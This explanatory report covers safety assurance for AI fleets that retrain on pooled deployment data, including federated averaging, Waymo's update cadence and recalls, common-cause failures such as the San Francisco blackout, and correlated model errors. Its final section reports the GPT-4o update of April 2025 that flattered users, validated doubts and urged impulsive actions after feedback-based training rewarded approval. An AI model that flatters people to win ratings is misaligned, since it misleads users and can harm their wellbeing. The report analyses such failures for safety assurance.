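# Safety assurance for AI systems that learn from pooled deployment data across many units

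## How a fleet learns from its own operation

In fleet learning, a developer improves an AI system with data from its own use. Each deployed copy of the system is a unit, such as a car, a robot, a medical device or a running instance of a software assistant. The units that run the same model, or versions of it, make up a fleet. The developer combines the data recorded during their operation, called pooled deployment data, trains a new version of the model on it and sends that version back to all the units. Driverless taxis and some coding assistants improve in this way.

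Training on fleet data raises a problem for safety assurance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes assurance as the work that provides "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable". Such a justification applies to a particular product, but a developer who trains on fleet data keeps replacing the product with versions partly shaped by the fleet's operation.

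The running example is an invented fleet of 4,000 driverless cars. Each car drives 150 miles a day, so the fleet drives 600,000 miles a day, or 4.2 million a week. These numbers are close to those of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo has said that its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. By its count, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, which would take the invented fleet about fifteen months.

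### The loop, from recording to release

The first step is to record each unit's operation. Each car has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A log stores their readings, the model's output at each moment, and how the car then moved. A coding assistant's log instead stores the code on the screen, the suggestion, and whether the user accepted it.

Six hundred thousand miles of driving a day produce far more data than a developer can use, and most of it shows nothing unusual, so the developer selects a small set of events from the complete log. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate model, the Critic, that scans driving logs and flags poor driving. Riders and local communities report further cases, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Every later step in the loop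 depends on this selection, because an event that neither the Critic nor any person picks out will not reach the next version's training data.

The selected events then need labels or scores. A label gives the right answer for an input, such as "cyclist" for a patch of an image, while a score rates a piece of behaviour. Waymo produces labels with software it calls auto-labelers, and also generates a better manoeuvre to train on for each flagged event.

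Training uses those examples and the current model to produce a candidate for the next version. Waymo begins with large "teacher" models, which cannot run on a car in real time, and trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do, a process called distillation. It also runs an inner loop entirely in a simulator, where the driving model improves by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards and penalties). Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human driving. It now has far more driverless mileage than recorded human driving, so much of the training data for each new version comes from the driving of earlier versions.

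Testing determines whether the candidate goes further. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the process into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Its verification stage uses a data set that the developers produced independently of the training set. A model that fails goes back for more training or data. When a model passes, any later argument about its safety will draw on the verification result as evidence.

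Waymo tests its candidates in the simulator, and the Critic checks that each fix works. The company presents the Critic as a safeguard against a driving model "grading its own homework", but the safeguard is only partial because the Critic, the simulator and the driving model all derive from the Waymo Foundation Model. A gap in that model could weaken the driving and its evaluation in the same situations.

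Safety tests need a definition of safety. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk, following the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car entering a closed lane at speed. The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the developer intends the system to work. A developer can shrink that domain when a hazard appears. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes an example. In May 2026, after several of its cars had driven into freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the causes.

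In some industries, a regulator must certify a product before release, which means formally finding that its design meets the rules. For example, an aircraft that already holds a standard airworthiness certificate must go through certification again to incorporate AI, according to the FAA. Elsewhere, the decision to release rests largely with the developer. Either way, the decision can be supported by an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), each decision applies to one configuration of the system and one deployment, and the company must determine readiness again when the software, the vehicle or the operating area changes.

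After the decision, the update replaces the old version on each car and recording begins again. The cars now behave a little differently, so they also encounter slightly different situations.

### Two ways to pool the data

In the loop that Waymo describes, units send their data to the developer, who pools it and trains the model in one place. In federated learning, units train on their own data and send only model changes, which a server combines. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which appeared at a conference in 2017. They designed it with phones in mind. The text people type on a phone includes passwords and private messages, and federated learning lets a next-word prediction model learn from it without any server storing it.

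Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the units and sends them the current model. Each of those units trains the model on its own examples and returns the result. The server then applies an aggregation rule, here a weighted average:

new model = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

In this formula, wₖ is the model that unit k returns, nₖ is the number of training examples on unit k, and n is the total for all units in the round. A model is a long list of numbers called parameters, and the server averages each parameter separately. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 when the round begins and three units take part.

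| Unit | Examples (nₖ) | Weight (nₖ / n) | Value after local training | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 1,000 | 1.0 | | 0.61 |

The new shared value is 0.61. A plain average of the three would be 0.53, and the difference comes from C, which holds most of the data. Unit A's examples lowered the parameter, but it has risen in the version A gets back. If A works in unusual surroundings, the new version may suit it less well than the old one.

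McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging whole models can, in general, produce an arbitrarily bad model. But if every unit takes part and makes exactly one training step over all its data, the weighted average is identical to the model that one step on the pooled data would have produced. With many local steps per round, this equality no longer holds, and the method depends on all units starting the round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on 600 images of its own. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. The extra local steps cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with the one-step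 method.

This method suits some fleets better than others. McMahan and colleagues describe the ideal task as one where data from real use is better than any substitute, the data is private or bulky, and labels arise naturally from use. A keyboard easily meets the last condition because the next word the user types is the label. A car meets it only in part, because its log records what happened next but not what a better driver would have done. Waymo supplies that answer with models too large to run on the car.

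Federated learning also makes strange model changes harder to investigate, because engineers have no access to the raw data and cannot look up the examples that caused them. It protects users' privacy only partially. McMahan and colleagues note that for some simple language models, the change that a phone sends reveals exactly which words its user entered.

### Learned systems and learning systems

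The FAA bases its approach to safety on when the model in use changes, rather than where training happens. A learned system ("learned AI" in the FAA's terms) has a model that stays fixed in use and changes only when the developer releases a new version, while the model in a learning system ("learning AI") changes during use, without a separate release. The FAA chose these terms over "off-line" and "on-line" learning because people might take "on-line" to mean learning over an internet connection.

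A learned system does not change during operation, so engineers can test each version before release. The FAA expects them to assure version 13 separately from version 12, even if the only difference is some extra training on data from version 12's service. A learning system keeps changing as it operates. The FAA says "it is not possible to qualify each version" of such a system, so assurance has to cover the learning process itself, which the agency treats as a research topic. The agency is concerned that the system may learn something inaccurate, or something true only in one place, and fall below the standard it met at the start. This is harder to manage in a fleet, because if each of the 4,000 cars adapted on its own, they would soon be running 4,000 different models, each with only 150 miles of driving a day as evidence.

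A learned system can use either method of pooling. For example, a phone may train a copy of its keyboard model overnight. The keyboard is a learned system if it keeps using the old version until the developer ships the new averaged model, and a learning system if it switches to the phone's newly trained copy immediately.

### How often real fleets update

Waymo's cars use learned models. The company collects data continuously, but it puts a retrained model on the road only after using what it calls its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk". How often it releases retrained models is not public. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo refers to a "normal software release cadence" without specifying the interval between releases.

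Waymo's recall filings show that a new software version takes days or weeks to spread, during which parts of the fleet run different versions. A release dated 7 November 2024 was on the entire fleet by 26 December, seven weeks later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on collisions with chains and gates. The release of 20 August 2025 reached most cars in mid-September. Urgent fixes spread faster. One went out in increments to 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, outside the usual schedule, and the software that dealt with construction zones took from 16 to 29 June 2026 to reach every car capable of driverless operation.

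Software assistants can be updated much faster. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on the reactions of its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor produces a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, as often as every five hours. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from people's work with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts the users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the model's parameters, runs test suites to catch significant regressions, and releases the new checkpoint if the results are good. In trials that compared versions on live users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Both figures measure usefulness,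 and a rare but serious error would hardly change them.

Tab, the Cursor model that predicts a programmer's next edit, completes the loop even faster. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that rolling out a checkpoint and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In their simplified example, a suggestion scores 0.75 points if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while making no suggestion scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so training for the highest score yields a model that makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The actual rule is more complicated but works on the same principle, and the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

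Cursor releases new Tab models quickly because its training method requires examples of what the current model does. After each adjustment, the existing examples come from an outdated model, so Cursor has to release the new one to users to collect more. Release is therefore part of training at Cursor, whereas Waymo releases its models after training and testing are finished.

Both Cursor models still count as learned systems under the FAA's definitions, despite the word "online" in the Tab paper's title, because each checkpoint stays fixed until another replaces it. But that classification is less reassuring when updates come this quickly. The FAA observes that having to assure each update limits how often a developer can issue one. Composer's checks fit inside a five-hour cycle because they are automated tests. A developer could not release new car software four times a day if each version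 needed weeks of simulation and road driving before anyone could vouch for it.

For phone keyboards and robots, developers appear to have published no comparable intervals. McMahan and colleagues expected each phone to join only a small number of training rounds per day, while charging and on an unmetered connection, but this does not show how often a new model is released. There is less evidence on robots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys robot models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers usually train these models to imitate demonstrations, many of them recorded while a person controlled the robot remotely. One collection, Open X-Embodiment, pools about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions, but people gathered these data for training. A model trained on such a collection remains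 a learned system as long as its parameters stay fixed on the robot. Retraining a working fleet on data from its own service would be a further step.

### What pooling changes

A worn brake endangers one car, whereas a flaw in a shared model is present in all 4,000 once the update has finished spreading and can appear wherever the conditions for it arise. In November 2026 Waymo's taxis entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Repairs are also delivered through updates, so the construction-zone software of June 2026 could reach every driverless car in two weeks without a visit to a garage.

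Pooling also lets more people influence the model. Only the developer's staff write the code of a conventional product, but in a fleet, anyone whose behaviour ends up in the logs has some effect on training, including riders, other drivers and programmers who accept or reject a suggestion. Most have a tiny effect and do not know about it. But unit C in the example above supplied 60% of the new model because it held 60% of the data, and the averaging rule includes no check on what that data contained. McMahan and colleagues listed units that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems of a deployed system but left them outside the scope of their study.

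Evidence also goes out of date sooner when software is updated more often, because each mile in the record was driven by a particular version. The hypothetical fleet would collect 29.4 million miles on a version that stayed in service for seven weeks, but only 125,000 miles on one that lasted five hours. How much those miles can be used as evidence about the next version depends on how similarly the two behave, which the developer cannot assume after retraining and has to test.

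## Why one flaw can strike many units at once

A common-cause failure is the failure of several units from one shared cause. It can happen in any fleet of similar machines, but identical models make it more likely, because two cars running the same model version on the same sensor readings will produce practically the same output, even when that output is wrong.

A flaw in the model can make many cars fail together if they meet the conditions that expose it at about the same time. If the model misjudges one rare type of trailer, the cars will meet it at different times and places, and the failures will look like unrelated accidents. But if it misjudges dark traffic lights, a power cut could expose the flaw in hundreds of cars within minutes.

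### Independent and shared failures

Suppose each of the 4,000 cars in the invented fleet has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of a given failure, such as stopping in a traffic lane and staying there. The expected number of failures is 4,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.4 a day, or 146 a year.

If the cars fail independently, the daily count closely follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, unrelated events:

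P(k failures) = e^(−0.4) × 0.4^k / k!

The formula predicts no failures on 67% of days, one on 27%, and two or more on 6%. The probability of ten or more on the same day is about 2 in 100 billion. A few tow trucks would be enough for this fleet.

Now suppose a single trigger causes all the failures. It has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each day, and when it does, all 4,000 cars fail. Each car's risk is the same as before, and so is the average of 0.4 failures a day. But the chance that the whole fleet fails on at least one day in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^365, or about 3.6%.

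A failure rate per mile cannot distinguish these two fleets, and a short record can be misleading. The fleet with the shared trigger has a 96.4% chance of going a year without a failure, so it would usually look safer than the fleet with 146 scattered failures. The developer would need to wait about 82 years for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger once. Adding cars would not shorten the wait, because each day is a single trial of the trigger, however many cars are on the road.

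### The beta factor

Most fleets will have both independent and common-cause failures. Reliability engineers use the beta factor, β, for the share of a unit's failures that come from common causes. The simplest model assumes that a common cause disables every unit. If β is 10% in the example, the cars have an average of 0.36 independent failures a day, and the chance that all 4,000 fail on a given day is 1 in 100,000. Even with a β of 1%, the daily chance that the whole fleet fails is 1 in a million, which is 50,000 times the chance of ten independent failures on one day.

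Counting past failures is a poor way to estimate β for such a fleet. With a β of 10%, a typical year's log would contain about 131 scattered failures and no shared ones, so counting would give an estimate of zero. The developer has to build the estimate from a list of conditions that can affect many cars at once, such as power cuts, storms, map errors and lost connections. For each condition, the developer needs to know how often it occurs, how many cars it reaches, and how likely the model is to fail in it.

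For example, suppose a power cut reaches 800 cars once every two years and the model fails in 5% of them. That is 40 failures per power cut, or 20 a year. If the fleet has 146 failures a year in total, this condition alone gives a β of about 14%. The developer can get the 5% from simulation, but has to measure it again for each version. The estimate omits any conditions that nobody thought to list.

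### How a flaw reaches many cars

One flaw can strike many units at once when their shared model encounters a condition that its training did not prepare it for. This happens more often as deployment grows. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars kept running into unexpected situations as the company expanded to 15 US cities. Miller reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) that one such condition, closed freeway ramps, led to a recall of nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026. In these cases, the flaw may have been in the model long before conditions exposed it.

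An update can also introduce a new flaw, as happens with conventional software. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, and in late 2025 airlines had to restore an earlier version of a flight-control program on many Airbus A320-family aircraft. The timing of such failures depends partly on how quickly the developer rolls out the update.

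Finally, the cars may share a service that cannot handle requests from many of them at once. Driverless cars can send a request to remote assistance, where a person looks at the situation and advises the car. Suppose each car in the invented fleet sends one request a day, and ten operators can each answer one a minute. Requests then arrive at about three a minute on average, and the operators can handle ten. If a power cut causes 1,000 cars to send a request within ten minutes, the operators will answer only 100 in that time, and the last of the remaining 900 cars will wait another hour and a half. Each request may be sensible, and a test of a single car would find nothing wrong.

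### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's remote assistance became overloaded in this way on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet. It paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves.

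The overload took hours to develop. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout. Requests built up as the blackout continued into the evening and more cars reached dark junctions.

Waymo's account does not give the number of stalled cars. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, put the number at over 1,500. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so the number of separate cars may be lower than the authority's figure.

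According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and at least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo's phone line for emergency workers could not keep up with calls. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

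Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about each car alone, but the rule for requesting confirmation was part of every car's design, and it became dangerous only when many cars applied it at once. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for an operator whose systems treat each car as independent.

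### Mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributed the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. It also described several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

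Baidu has not confirmed that explanation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that service returned to some outer districts in August, but that the company had still not disclosed the cause by early September. If the commentary is right, the stoppage could have happened without any error in perception or driving. Stopping is a reasonable response for one car that loses its connection, but it blocks main roads when a hundred cars do it at once. A draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would require cars to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance with their own systems.

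In a smaller stoppage on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) that some ran out of charge and blocked the road. The shared cause was the traffic jam, which kept many cars from reaching a charger.

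Waymo had already reduced the number of cars on the road when heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November, and it paused its whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) described only two stranded cars. Advance warning probably helped, since a storm, unlike a substation fire, can be forecast. A taxi company can accept the loss of its entire service more easily than a hospital can accept the loss of a fleet of medical devices it depends on.

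### Running different models

A developer could limit the damage by putting different models on different cars. Suppose the hypothetical fleet runs four models, each on 1,000 cars, and each car still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per day. The table compares this fleet with one that runs a single model. In the last row, 30% of each car's failures come from a trigger that affects all four models, and the rest come from triggers that affect only one model.

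| Arrangement | Average failures per day | Chance per year of a day with 1,000 or more failures | Chance per year of a day when all 4,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one shared trigger | 0.4 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Four models, a separate trigger for each | 0.4 | 13.6% | Practically zero |
| Four models, 30% of failures from a common trigger | 0.4 | 10.7% | 1.1% |

Using four models instead of one replaces rare failures of the whole fleet with more frequent failures of a quarter of it, without reducing the average number of cars that fail. That may be a good exchange if a city can cope with 1,000 stalled cars but not 4,000. The gain depends on how often different models fail under the same conditions.

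The classic evidence comes from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), which tested the idea that independently written programs could run side by side and outvote one another's errors. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

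The programs were individually reliable. On more than 99.9% of the tests, 23 succeeded, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared errors came from the difficulty of the problem. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited.

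Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one small problem and did not show that multiple versions were useless. But later work gave little reason to expect separate development alone to make failures independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

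Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs shared the same geometrical mistake, even when they were written in different languages by models from different companies.

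Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. Much of that gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, since one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. A majority vote cannot remove an error that two of the three programs share. A mixed fleet in which each car runs only one model also cannot use voting, so it would not get this reduction in failures.

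Direct comparisons of AI models also show correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would have given 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

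Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates coincidence from correlation. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Part of the rate of shared errors is the overlap expected by chance. Gorbett and colleagues used signals from inside language models to measure how often pairs of models accepted the same false statement. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the signals, the rate rose slightly.

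When failures are rare, the correlation term is much larger than the chance term. If each of two driving models fails on 1 in 10,000 days, the chance term is only 1 in 100 million. A correlation of 0.26 would make joint failure about 2,600 times as likely. Reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint failures by about 28%, which is useful but leaves the models far from independent. These correlations come from language models judging statements, and developers appear to have published no equivalent for driving models.

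Correlations between pairs may also understate the chance that all models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them were wrong on 5.2% of mathematics questions. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed figure rests on 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a fleet operator would worry most about this kind of simultaneous failure.

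A mixed fleet also has practical drawbacks. The developer would have to test four models, each of which would collect 150,000 miles a day instead of 600,000. If all four learned from the same pooled data, they could also inherit the same gaps. Different models would have helped little in San Francisco if they had all sent their requests to the same operators.

### Repairs also reach every car

A shared model has a large advantage when failures are scattered, because a developer can learn from one car's failure and fix the flaw in all the others. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo began sending all its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

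In the invented fleet, a flaw that causes 0.4 scattered failures a day would cause 146 in a year if nobody corrected it. If the developer finds the cause within 30 days and a successful repair reaches every car within another 14, the total is at most about 18. Cars with separately trained models would not benefit as easily, because a correction to one model might not work in another.

Pooling data helps much less when one trigger affects the whole fleet on the same day, because there are no earlier failures to learn from. 4,000 cars may have stopped before an engineer identifies the cause. The developer can prevent the first such event only by finding the flaw in testing or by limiting how many cars can encounter the trigger at once.

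## How the learning loop creates errors without an attacker

Even if no one tampers with the pooled data, a developer can repair a flaw across the fleet only if the flaw shows up in that data, and every retraining can add errors that the previous version did not make.

### Hazards that never enter the pool

Software on the car does part of the selection by selecting which recordings to upload. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of upload trigger. A rule-based trigger applies a threshold to a raw signal, such as the deceleration in a crash. A semantic trigger detects a concept, such as an ambulance in the camera image. An error-based trigger responds to a gap between expected and observed behaviour, for instance when the output of a second model, running in "shadow mode" without control of the car, differs from that of the first.

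All three can miss a hazard that the driving model does not detect. If the model misses a fallen branch, the car will not brake for it or list it among nearby objects. A shadow model trained on the same data may miss it too. Unless the car hits the branch, the log will look like one from an ordinary drive.

A model that detects a hazard only some of the time also skews the pooled data. Suppose the invented fleet passes 200 fallen branches a day, half of them at night, and the model detects 80% of them by day and 10% at night. A semantic trigger will upload 80 daytime examples and 10 night-time ones. Night accounts for half of the encounters but only 11% of the examples, so the next version has the least training data for the conditions in which the current one is weakest.

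*Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) deliberately created such gaps to test their effect. A detector trained without any images of tow trucks identified none of the tow trucks in a special test set. Another, trained without images of haze or fog, was right on 6 of 15 hazy images. The paper proposes comparing the training data with an ontology, a structured list of the objects and conditions the system should expect. This check flagged both gaps, but it cannot detect that the data lacks something if the ontology omits it too. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies a similar idea before data collection, planning drives to cover as many required conditions as possible in the fewest kilometres.

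In federated learning, the choice of units determines which data the model learns from. *Sense4FL* (2025) compared ways of choosing which vehicles train a shared object detector. When the chosen vehicles' data did not represent the region, the model was biased and missed some objects.

Another countermeasure is to upload random stretches of driving, whether or not a trigger fires. This works well for common errors but badly for rare ones. If the invented fleet uploads one mile in every thousand, it sends 600 miles a day. A hazard that occurs once per 100,000 miles will occur six times a day across the fleet but appear in the random sample only about once every 167 days. The developer therefore also needs reports from people. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that in 19 of 36 public AI incidents, no monitoring alert fired and the problem was discovered through an audit, a manual review or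 a user's complaint. The sample is small and consists of incidents with documented harm, so it does not give a rate for AI systems in general.

Caution about new data can lead to a worse selection of training data. *Robust by Design* (2026) describes a model for images of kidney disease that retrains only on new images that resemble the old ones and that it classifies with high confidence. Retraining barely changed the model's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The filter protects existing performance, but it also keeps out the unfamiliar images the model could learn most from.

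*RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) used software to flag moments when a simulated robot's model seemed uncertain, then collected expert demonstrations starting from those moments. Adding these to the original training data raised the success rate from 59.8% to 72.4%. Adding the same number of demonstrations from the start of each task raised it to only 60.2%. Uncertainty is therefore a useful trigger for collecting demonstrations, though it will not catch errors that the model makes confidently.

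### Models that shape their own training data

A forecast about an epidemic can prompt public health measures that slow the epidemic, according to *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020). Performative prediction is the study of learning problems where using a model changes the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the same effect in recommender systems and traffic prediction, where developers train new models on data that earlier models influenced.

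Suppose a driving model predicts that a share θ of drivers will let the car merge, and the car merges more assertively when θ is higher. Assertive merging makes more drivers give way, so the true share is 0.3 + 0.5θ. If the model predicts 20%, the cars will record 40%. After retraining, the model predicts 40% and the cars record 50%. The next two rounds give 55% and 57.5%, and the sequence approaches 60%, where the prediction matches the data.

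*Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data that it produces returns the same model. In symbols, a stable model θ* satisfies

θ* = argmin over θ of E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

where D(θ*) is the distribution of data when θ* is in use, and argmin picks the model with the lowest expected loss on those data.

Retraining does not always settle. In the merging example, the distance from 60% halves each round because the coefficient of θ is 0.5. With a coefficient above 1, each round would move the prediction further away. According to the summary in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard proofs that retraining settles require the data to respond weakly to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the loss curves.

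A stable model is also not necessarily the most accurate or the safest. At 60%, the merging prediction has an average squared error of 0.24. If the model predicted that everyone would give way, 80% of drivers would do so and the error would fall to 0.20. A training method that allowed for the model's own influence would therefore select the car that forces its way in, because its behaviour makes other drivers easier to predict. Accuracy is the wrong target here, so the developer has to limit assertiveness separately.

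Feedback can also remove data. If a planner learns to avoid a difficult junction, its cars stop recording that junction, and later versions have no examples to learn from. Waymo's training data is exposed to this because so much of it comes from driving by earlier versions.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* cites results showing that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise feedback loops. For generative models that train on their own output, a 2023 survey also called *Performative Prediction* reports that retraining converges if the generated share of the data is small enough. A car developer could keep recordings of human driving and of older versions in the training set, and send cars with safety drivers to places that the planner avoids. Releasing less often may also help. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* warns that releasing models too often can shift the data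 so much that retraining has difficulty converging. This is a concern for any developer that releases every few hours. The EU AI Act has a clause on feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback caused problems in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger users' mental health and encourage emotional over-reliance.

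OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. By OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal and changes involving memory and fresher data together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each of these changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

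The new version generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured flattery.

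OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The small trial was a weak check on this fault because OpenAI's trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial for the same reason it did well in training.

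The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model's behaviour was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as grounds for blocking a release. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measures or testers' judgement, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline tests and user trials, let volunteers try some versions early, and describe known limitations when it announces an update. It said it was also revising how it uses feedback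 in training to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

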